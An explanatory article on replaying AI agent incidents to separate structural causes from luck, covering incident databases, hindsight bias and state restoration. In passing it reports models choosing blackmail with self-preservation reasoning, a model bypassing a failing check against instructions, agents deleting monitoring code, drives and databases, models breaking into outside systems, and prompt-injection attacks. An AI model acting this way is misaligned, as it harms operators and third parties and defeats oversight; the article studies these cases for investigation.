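# Replaying AI incidents: counterfactual simulation and the lessons it supports

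## What it means to replay an AI incident

Counterfactual simulation is a way of investigating incidents, events in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or went against its operator's intent. An investigator restores the situation from before the harm, lets the same system act again, usually many times, and counts how often the harm recurs. The investigator can also change one thing beforehand, such as an instruction or a permission, and see whether the count changes. Each rerun from the restored state is a replay. The method matters more now that language models take actions as well as answer questions. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists refunding customers, cancelling orders, editing inventories and modifying code among the tasks such systems carry out.

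In an invented case, an online shop has a language model handle its customer messages. The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of delivery. A customer whose coffee grinder arrived 47 days ago writes, "refund for grinder agreed pls confirm". The customer means to ask for a refund, but without a question mark the message looks like a statement that someone at the shop has already agreed to one, which nobody has. The system should refuse, but instead it looks up the order, opens the refund policy, sends $140 to the customer's card and writes a polite confirmation.

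The shop's engineers could read the log, notice the words "refund agreed", and conclude that an ambiguous message misled the system. They would record this in a post-mortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what should change. Or they could restore the conversation to the moment after the message arrived, with the order database and policy page as they were then, and run it again 200 times. This would show how often the system gives the refund, which the log of the original run can't show. If nearly all the runs end in a refund, something lasting in the setup produces it, but if only a handful do, the original refund was a rare event.

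*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) objects to log-reading in general on the grounds that a label assigned to a finished record cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. One of the paper's examples is MAST, a catalogue of 14 failure types that researchers drew from 150 records. MAST's creators report that failures to verify work are also frequent in successful runs, so a skipped check in a failed run may explain very little.

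Even the reasons a model writes down can be a poor guide to why it acted. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines a test scenario in which four models resorted to blackmail. Their written reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader of the log would take for the motive. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times. Removing the self-preservation content hardly changed the distribution of outcomes. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

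The right remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating model behaviour, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if it meant to escape monitoring, it will get round the filter.

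### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

A language model by itself only produces text. To send a refund, for example, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, carries out its requests and returns the results. The model and harness together make up an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating both together. A replay that runs the model from the incident in a different harness therefore tests a different agent.

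A run's trajectory is the full record of its instructions, reasoning, actions, tool results and outcome. In the refund case, it starts with the shop's standing instructions and ends with the polite confirmation. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's final message from what has actually changed in the world. For example, an agent may report that a flight is booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the refund case, the change that matters to the shop is whether the $140 left its account.

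Before they start counting, investigators also have to decide what qualifies as the same failure, such as whether to include a $20 goodwill credit. In the simulated retail back office that Canale and Soulis built, a program compares every refund with the correct amount to the cent, so nobody has to make that judgment.

The oversight setting consists of the permissions, monitoring, approval steps and system instructions under which the model runs. Suppose the shop lets its agent send up to $200 without approval. With a limit of $100, an employee would have had to approve the grinder refund and might have checked the delivery date.

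### Why the same input can lead to different actions

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator usually sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a refund desk with four possible next moves. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order (score 2.5) has a probability of 63.7%, escalating to a human (1.35) has 20.2%, asking a clarifying question (1.0) has 14.2%, and denying the request (−1.0) has 1.9%.

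The software often samples from the options instead of always taking the most likely one. It divides a line from 0 to 1 into four segments, each as long as one option's probability, then draws a random number and takes the option whose segment contains it. For the same customer message, a draw of 0.50 leads to the order lookup and a draw of 0.70 sends the case to a human.

A program generates these random numbers, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole series. With the same seed, model, input and computing conditions, the agent produces the same text again. Changing only the seed redraws every random choice.

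Small differences grow because each token becomes part of the input for the next one. A different word early on can lead the agent to make a different tool call, which returns a different result for the agent to work from. In an ordinary chat, this might only change the wording of a reply, but here it can change whether the customer gets $140.

Fixing the seed does not guarantee an exact repeat. Hydari and Iqbal explain that commercial services process many users' requests in batches, and that the make-up of a batch can shift a model's scores very slightly. When two tokens are almost tied, that shift is enough to change which one the model picks, even with sampling switched off. The seed also doesn't control the refund policy, which someone may edit between the incident and the replay.

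### What an investigator can change

Resampling means rerunning the same model from the same point, usually many times, without changing anything. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the situation before the rerun. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) treats resampling as the null case and adds four interventions that an investigator can make at any step: force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history the model sees, or have another model take over from there. In the refund case, the options look like this.

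| Part of the situation | A possible change | What holds it still otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | A new seed | The same seed and computing conditions |
| Customer's message | The missing question mark | The saved conversation |
| Tool result | A policy page with the 30-day limit in its first line | A saved copy of the page |
| Agent's action | A compulsory check of the delivery date | The recorded action |
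| Model | Another model from this step on | The same model version |
| Oversight setting | Human approval above $100 | The same permissions and instructions |

Some interventions change only where a statement appears to come from and keep its wording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them as coming from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. For the shop, a natural test would be to move "refund agreed" from the customer's message to an internal note.

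A replay with a change reveals little unless it is compared with an unchanged one, because an agent may do better on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis build that comparison into their scoring. They restore a failed run by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matches the record byte for byte. Then they replace one action and let the same agent continue on its own five times. They also run five continuations with the original action, and subtract their success rate from the success rate with the replacement.

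Their preparations also suggest how unstable failures can be. The researchers started with 124 failed runs and had the agents attempt each task twice more. Only 78 met their test for a systematic failure, which was at least two failures in three attempts. They then replayed each of those five times with nothing changed, and set aside 16 that succeeded at least twice. That left 62, half the original number. The proportion may not carry over to other systems, because the agents ran on deliberately small models and five replays give only a rough estimate. Still, a post-mortem on any of the discarded failures could easily have named a cause even though the agent often succeeded without any fix.

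### Structural causes and luck

A failure's recurrence rate is the share of replays in which it happens again. A structural cause is a lasting condition that, if changed, would materially shift that rate. Luck is the variation in outcome between replays when every stated condition stays fixed, so what counts as luck depends on which conditions are stated.

When engineers replay the grinder conversation with the customer's exact message, that message is a fixed condition in all 200 runs, and only the random draws count as luck. If they instead want to know how the agent handles late refund requests in general, they can start each replay with a message from a different customer. The wording then varies too, so the lack of a question mark in the original message also counts as bad luck, since another customer would have typed one.

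Over a year's traffic the same wording stops being luck. Some fairly steady share of customers will write messages like this one, and the overall rate of wrong refunds depends on that share:

overall rate = s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₂

where s is the share of ambiguous messages, r₁ the rate of wrong refunds when the message is ambiguous, and r₂ the rate when it is clear. The shop can lower s with a web form that has separate buttons for requesting a refund and for asking about an approved one. It can lower r₁ by making the agent look for a recorded approval before it pays. Both are lasting conditions, although the one customer's typing was an accident.

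Similarly, chance determines the result of each random draw, but the operator sets the temperature, which affects how likely each move is. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the least likely move, denying the request, has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.9% at a temperature of 2. An operator who raises the temperature will see rare events more often, though each will look like a fluke in its own log.

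So a recurrence rate has to come with a list of what the replay held fixed, because two honest investigators with different lists can disagree about whether the shop was unlucky. The central questions about replay are whether it separates structural causes from bad luck better than a written post-mortem does, and how its results can mislead.

### Three questions about one failure

To estimate how often this agent would grant this refund, the engineers resample its response many times from the restored moment, without changing anything, and count how often it grants the refund. The resulting rate is a forecast for conversations like this one.

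Finding out what would change how often an incident happens requires an intervention and a comparison of two rates. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an example with Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that investigators told to add an automatic check to a code library and then commit a file. Errors already in the library made the check fail, which blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions. It did so less often as the investigators reduced the number of errors, which fits the explanation that it was avoiding a lot of work.

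We can also ask whether the agent would have refused in this very run if the customer had typed the question mark. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) argues that such a question about an individual case differs in kind from a question about what a cause does in general. Its example is a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual cases. The court was prepared to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and it found the individual claim unproven in both test cases. Data on other patients bear directly on the general claim. In an individual case, we already know that the woman took the drug and fell ill, and the only uncertainty is whether one led to the other. The paper concludes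 that answers to such individual questions remain partly arbitrary, though extra information can narrow the range.

A made-up example shows where the arbitrariness comes from. Suppose 40 of 100 replays fail by ending in a refund with the original message, and 10 of 100 do with the question mark added. These counts are consistent with more than one answer to how many of the 40 refunds the question mark would have prevented. If it only ever prevents refunds, the 10 runs would have failed either way, so it prevents 30 of the 40, or 75%. If it also makes some runs fail that would otherwise have gone well, all 10 could be runs of that kind, in which case it prevents all 40.

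Reusing the original seed does not settle what would have happened, because the result also depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. In the toy example, a draw of 0.70 sent the case to a human. If the four options were listed on the line in the opposite order, the same draw would lead to the order lookup, even though every probability would be unchanged. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point that two causal models can predict the same result for every possible intervention and still differ on what would have happened in a single case.

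They choose one model of the randomness and state it. In this model, each candidate token gets its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the token with the highest total is chosen. They infer what noise could have produced the text that the language model actually wrote, then reuse that noise after the change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) adopts the same scheme partly because it is stable, meaning that the original token stays unless the change has made it less likely relative to the others. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method also always raises the probability of the token that in fact occurred. Favoring what really happened is a reasonable assumption, but more replays cannot test it. With the round numbers above, the engineers can tell the shop that a missing question mark makes this refund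 four times as likely. The counts alone show only that the probability that it caused this particular $140 loss is between 75% and 100%.

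## Incident databases and written post-mortems

Most AI incidents are written up but never replayed. A few organisations collect the write-ups in databases, which companies, regulators and researchers use to work out what goes wrong with AI systems.

### Who collects AI incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs one of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AIID counts near harms and alleged harms as well as proven ones. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review each entry using public sources, according to Our World in Data (2026). The database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026 (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Each entry links the press coverage to the companies involved. Incident 1604, for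 example, concerns OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and has 12 reports attached.

Editors can label an incident's causes using one of several schemes. In the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, they name a technical cause and mark it as "known" or "potential". But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. The labels are also broad. For example, one entry lists "distributional bias" as the cause of a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that fuller information could show something more precise, such as whether the instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers had skewed its training.

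The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,660 entries on December 5, 2026, because software collects them from the news. It includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. That day's newest entries included a student who cheated in exams with AI and a speech by the head of MI6 about AI risks. Two entries from the day before described the same fall in the price of bitcoin. AI-generated labels cover the type of harm, the industry and the system's task. Each entry also has an AI-generated explanation of why it counts as an incident or a hazard, not of why the event happened.

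The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label existing reports from the AIID. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its causal labels cover whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. The grinder refund would probably be labelled "AI, unintentional, after deployment", as would many other agent failures that have nothing else in common.

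*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had 44 entries in mid-2026. It includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. METR had itself found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and kept only the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

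A language model scores each of the 44 incidents for deception and for overreach, which METR (2026) defines as how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope. The scale is based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The scores help a company decide what monitoring it needs, but they do not cover why the agent misbehaved.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection, requires information about how the agent failed, which the OECD's monitor does not. It matches each case within its scope to a list of agent security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security.

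### What the counts leave out

Between May and July 2026, the AIID added 25 entries about political influence operations, and 14 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of faked election videos there prompted a search of the local press that then worked back to earlier cases. The search preserved cases that the international press had missed, but a reader who took the counts at face value could conclude that Kosovo had become a world centre of AI propaganda. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

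Press coverage distorts the counts as well. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news favour incidents that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, and tend to miss technical failures in which nobody died. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that these databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

The databases also omit runs in which nothing went wrong. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 lists several agents that reportedly deleted things they should have kept. One wiped a user's entire drive while trying to clear a project cache, and another deleted a company's production database while working on a test version. These cases may form a pattern, but to judge the risk of letting an agent clear a cache, we would also need to know how many times agents have done it without trouble, and nobody publishes that number.

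Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. A database that merges the repeats into one entry discards the information needed to calculate a recurrence rate.

Suppose we want to know whether some condition C, such as an ambiguous message, makes a failure F more likely. The comparison we need is

P(F | C) / P(F | not C) = [P(C | F) / P(not C | F)] ÷ [P(C) / P(not C)]

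where P(F | C) is the probability of failure when the condition is present, and P(C | F) is the share of failures in which it was present. An incident database can at best supply the first bracket on the right. The second describes all runs, including the uneventful ones.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example of how much this matters. They studied ActBench, a collection of 24,000 trajectories from 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and a version with an attack planted in something the agent will read. They wanted to know how successful attacks reach the agent, and could label the route in 266 pairs. Of the 9,199 successful attacks in those pairs, 84.9% arrived in service responses, the data that an outside service returns to the agent. The rest arrived through local files, the agent's memory or the descriptions of its tools.

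In ActBench, attacks through service responses succeeded in 57.9% of runs, and attacks by other routes in 56.5%. The formula gives 5.62 ÷ 5.49, or about 1.02. Most of the successful attacks came through service responses because ActBench uses that route in 225 of its 266 labelled pairs, or 84.6%. Anyone who saw only the successful attacks would tell developers to concentrate on service responses, even though the other routes succeeded almost as often.

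After Pakhomov and Nijkamp also adjusted for the type of attack and the harmful behaviour it aimed at, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for the other routes, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are consistent with service responses having considerably lower odds of success than the other routes, or about twice the odds.

They then tried to compare only runs in which the agent had definitely encountered the planted text. They could locate the encounter in 97% of the service-response trajectories but only 69% of the others. Among those runs, attacks succeeded 65.8% of the time through the other routes and 58.5% through service responses. They drew no conclusion because 69% fell just short of a minimum they had set before seeing the outcomes. ActBench's records could not settle the question even with a full count of uneventful runs, which no public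 incident database has. An experiment could come closer by planting the same text in the same task, once in a service response and once in a file, and running each version many times.

### What a report on an agent should contain

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and identify the information that would confirm or rule out each one. They sort causes into three groups. System factors stay the same wherever the agent runs, and include its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent does with its inputs, such as overlooking a fact or misreading a request. The grinder refund might involve all three, since the harness didn't require a date check, the message was ambiguous and the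 agent took it for an approval.

These categories produce hypotheses, but the public seldom has the evidence to test them. Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a request from its user or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Without the logs and the model's reasoning, outsiders also cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause.

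The paper separates what every incident report should include from more sensitive material that companies should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Type of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Extracts without personal or sensitive data | All inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times |
| The AI system | Exact version, temperature, seed and links to public documents | Training and design records, and a log of changes between versions |
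| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and access requirements | Each call and result, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The temperature and seed are there mainly so that investigators can reconstruct the incident, and the tool's state matters for the same reason. In the refund case, that state would include the policy page as it stood that day.

Companies delete much of this quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. If the shop's accountant notices the wrong refund six weeks later, there may be nothing left to restore. Outside investigators would also need access to the model.

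The recommendations are mostly about the run that went wrong, but following the advice to keep complete logs by default, at least for a while, would also preserve the uneventful runs. Those logs may be just as valuable, because a company could use them to work out how often its agent skips a date check in ordinary business.

### What the law asks about causes

The EU's AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues note that near misses do not count. Under Article 73, the deadline is 2 days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases. The duty begins when the provider has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of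 one.

A first report doesn't have to say much about why the system failed. The European Commission's template includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", but leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's proposed reporting framework is more detailed and distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, with categories such as misuse and human error. Sidhu and colleagues worry that open questions with little guidance will produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

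Another part of Article 73 may be more useful for replay. Before telling the authorities, a provider must not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a company patches its agent soon after an incident, replays of the patched agent may reveal little about the incident.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers fewer events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the company's internal use of a model, but it does not have to name a cause.

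Whether one type of incident is reportable still depends on how the developer explains the model's behaviour. This type covers a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm follows. Behaviour in tests designed to provoke such deception does not count. Deleting monitoring code might qualify if the model hid the deletion to escape monitoring, but might not if the model was confused. A developer may therefore have to decide why the model acted before knowing whether a report is required, and a log alone can be a poor basis for that decision.

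### How the outcome colours the account

Even when an incident record is complete, its readers know the outcome, which can make that outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. Readers who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21%, on average. Other groups read the same passage but were told who had won. Those told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

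An engineer who opens the refund log already knows about the missing $140, so "Refund agreed" will seem obviously misleading and the payment almost inevitable. The agent in a replay starts just before the payment and has no information about how the original run ended. Counting how often it issues the refund therefore gives a baseline unaffected by knowledge of the outcome, rather like the estimates of Fischhoff's uninformed readers.

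Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the quality of a decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in five studies with students (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students had all the information the doctor had, yet they tended to rate such decisions as better when the patient lived than when the patient died. Those the researchers asked said the outcome should not affect their ratings.

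Experts, too, judge the same decision more harshly when its outcome is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. The reviewers' task was close to that of someone writing a post-mortem, and a shift this large could reverse a verdict.

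Incident databases build this bias into their selection of cases. Suppose the shop's agent never checks delivery dates. Most customers who ask for refunds are within the 30 days, so the habit usually does no harm and nobody investigates it. The grinder refund attracts attention, and reviewers then describe the missing check as a one-time blunder. Engineers running replays can repeat the reviewers' mistake if they count only wrong refunds. They should also count skipped checks, even when the refund was right.

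The method of investigation also affects which causes investigators find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on the assumption that accidents develop through chains of causes, which may combine in complicated ways, and they focused mainly on people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers argue that investigators find the kinds of causes their manual covers, and then fix those. They did not test whether teams using different manuals would find different causes for the same accident, so their evidence that manuals affect findings is indirect.

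The argument also applies to AI incidents. An investigator who uses Ezell and colleagues' list will look for system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Language models that read trajectories to find the faulty step also miss certain kinds of fault. Replay has the same weakness, since it can only measure the effect of changes that someone thought to make. But it can also show that a suspected cause is wrong. If the engineers suspect the missing question mark and the refund rate stays the same when they add it, they have to look for another cause, whereas someone who writes a post-mortem can blame the question mark and never find out whether that was right.

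### What written accounts can reach

A replay of the agent cannot restore some causes of an incident. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) investigated the organisation as well as the foam. It found that engineers had tried to get photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and that managers had not pursued their requests. The board had to interview people and read their emails to learn about these requests. It also described years of budget and staff cuts, and pressure to keep to a launch schedule. It concluded that NASA's culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

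According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the agents' first bad behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Replays can show how often the agents attack, but they can't show who was supposed to be watching or whether anyone had raised concerns. In its proposal for independent investigations, METR therefore asks for interviews with staff as well as the ability to run the models.

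Accounts of ignored warnings also need a count of uneventful cases. Staff at a large organisation raise many concerns, most of which come to nothing, and after an accident the one that proved right stands out. The Columbia board did some of this counting and found that foam had come off in more than 80% of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. The figure helps explain why managers had come to regard foam as a maintenance problem, and it shows that a written investigation can include uneventful cases if investigators look for them.

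### "They should have"

In *The Field Guide to Understanding 'Human Error'* (third edition, 2014), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker criticises a common claim in accident reports, that the people involved "should have" or "could have" done something else. He argues that such a claim describes events that didn't happen, so it cannot explain the ones that did. Investigators know the outcome and can see which of many small decisions mattered, but the people involved could not. Dekker wants investigators to work out why an action made sense to those people, given what they knew and were trying to do at the time.

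Engineers can partly test a post-mortem's claims by measuring a counterfactual. For example, "The agent should have checked the delivery date" implies that a check would have prevented the refund. The engineers can replay the incident with the check forced. If wrong refunds fall from 40 in 100 replays to 5, that supports the claim. A fall to only 38 would mean the agent was looking up the date and issuing the refund anyway, so the post-mortem's recommendation would have been almost useless.

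However, the fall from 40 to 5 doesn't explain why the agent skipped the check, which is what Dekker would ask. To find out, the engineers have to change what the agent saw, for example by adding the question mark or moving the 30-day limit to the top of the policy page. The investigators of Kimi K2 Thinking did the same when they varied the number of errors. Forcing the model to obey would not have revealed why it disobeyed. Dekker's objection is a good reason to try changing the agent's situation before changing its actions.

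Hindsight also affects which counterfactuals investigators choose to measure. The engineers think of the delivery date because it turned out to matter. A compulsory check might also make the agent turn away customers with valid claims. The engineers would never see this by replaying one bad refund, so they should test the same change on a sample of ordinary conversations.

Replay may even strengthen the bias toward judging decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey also gave their students cases about gambles, and the students rated a gambler's thinking as worse when the option the gambler had rejected turned out well. A replay in which a different decision avoids the incident gives investigators the same kind of information, and it can make the original decision look foolish even if nothing available at the time pointed to the better option.

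Dekker's objection applies in full to the people in an incident. An employee at the shop decided that the agent could send up to $200 without approval. The engineers can replay the agent with a limit of $100, but they can't return the employee to the day of the decision and have them choose again 100 times. To understand the choice, they would have to ask what the employee knew about the agent then, and how many more approvals a day the staff would have had to handle under a lower limit.

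## Restoring an incident so that it can be run again

The shop's engineers can return the agent to the moment before the grinder refund only if they saved enough of the situation. They first need the message history as the model received it, which can differ from the full log because a harness often replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

Anthropic saw signs that such summaries matter while preparing *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. In one exercise, the harness summarised Claude Mythos 5's history twice in about 1,880 actions. Researchers later stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model said they might about 40% of the time just after the second summary,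 but almost never just before it. Rebuilding the moment after the summary from the full log would test the model in a situation that never occurred.

The next step is to restore the files and databases, including the policy page and the order record. Copying them back isn't always enough, because a running program also keeps data in memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found this when they copied saved database files back into AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The program kept using the old data in its memory and reported no error. They caught the problem only because they compared the restored data with the original.

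The engineers also need to restore the date. The grinder had arrived 47 days before the incident. If the engineers run the replay three weeks after the incident without resetting the clock, the agent will count 68 days and might refuse the request because it is so late.

A replay also needs the same harness, including its faults. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to give up, but a mistake in the harness stopped the command for ending the task from working. The model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into a third party's system. In a repaired harness, a replay would end at the first attempt to give up, so the failure would seem never to recur.

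The remaining items are the exact model version, the sampling settings, the result of every tool call and the position of every stream of random numbers. All of them have to come from the same moment. Suppose the engineers restore the conversation to a point after the payment and delete the payment from the message history. The database still shows the $140 payment, so the agent faces a combination that could not have arisen. The engineers should either restore a point before the payment or change the history and the database together.

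### Why hosted models vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the seed no longer matters. A hosted model's replies can still vary, because other requests in the same batch slightly shift its scores.

The shift comes from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000 twice, it rounds back to 1000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1001. Language models compute their scores from very long sums, often with 16-bit numbers that hold only two or three significant digits. The chip splits each sum into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests it is processing together.

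Engineers can prevent this by making the software add in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually slows it down. This is easier on machines they control. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated 34 model calls and two complete runs on their own setup, and every one matched the original bit for bit. They also sent repeated requests to a model hosted by another company, with the same seed and a temperature of 1, and none of the four pairs of replies matched. The sample is tiny, and the host may have ignored the seed. But a team using a model hosted by another company can't assume that a saved request will produce the same reply again.

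A single mismatch also makes the rest of a run hard to check. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated whole runs with the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls received different inputs from the original calls, so differences in their outputs could not show whether the model was consistent.

### The 24-state test

Randomness can come from the simulated environment as well as the model. For example, a simulated payment service might fail at random to test how an agent copes. A seed determines the series of random numbers the service uses, and the service takes them one at a time. To restore it exactly, the engineers need to know how far through the series it had got, as well as the seed.

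Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured what happens when a snapshot omits this position. They used AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment in which an agent calls tools to fill in hidden slots in a grid. In place of a language model, they ran a fixed script that had the right answers and tried each slot up to ten times, so any variation had to come from the environment. They chose 24 states across six subject areas, with grids of 5 or 21 hidden slots and stopping points one third or two thirds of the way through.

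The researchers checked their snapshots with a hash, a short code computed from the saved data that changes if the data change. With random tool failures switched off, restored copies passed all 144 checks. The researchers also made 45 deliberate changes to single fields, and the hash detected all of them, so the snapshots were sound by the usual standards.

They then let tool calls fail at random, at a rate of 5% or 20%, and compared each restored run with the live one. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the two runs differed.

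| Run compared with the live run | 5% failures | 20% failures |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh run with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| A state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| A restored snapshot with the same seed | 9 | 20 |
| A restored snapshot with the stream's position as well | 0 | 0 |

When only the seed was restored, the replay agreement rate (the share of cases in which a restored run behaves as the original did) was 15 in 24 at the lower failure rate and 4 in 24 at the higher one. Each copy started the series of random numbers from the beginning, while the live run was already partway through it. Restoring the position in the series as well raised agreement to 24 in 24 at both failure rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated that unrelated random numbers would have produced differences in about 45% and 84% of states. Restoring only the seed produced differences in 38% and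 83%, so it was hardly better than using unrelated numbers.

Five restored copies of each snapshot still agreed with one another in all 24 states, because every copy started from the same wrong position. An engineer who tested the restoration only by comparing copies would have missed the error. The test has to compare the copies with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions.

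The final grades never differed either, because the script kept trying until it succeeded. Anyone who checked only the outcomes would have reported perfect agreement. Differences during the run may matter more when a language model replaces the script. For instance, if a payment call fails, an agent might try again and pay the customer twice. The test didn't include a model, so how often such differences change an agent's behaviour is still unknown.

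Longer runs leave more room for this error. If each call fails with probability p, two unrelated series give the same result on any one call with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), and on n calls in a row with probability

(1 − 2p(1 − p))ⁿ

At a failure rate of 5%, that is 90.5% for one call but only about 14% for 20 calls.

### What has to match

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show that the agreement rate also depends heavily on what researchers compare. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in a set of 147 old AppWorld runs by a GPT-4o agent, without calling a model. One restoration used the settings declared for the original runs, including the seed, and the other also reset the random number generator before every step. A case counted as a match only if it matched twice, each time in a fresh process.

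| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict alone | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

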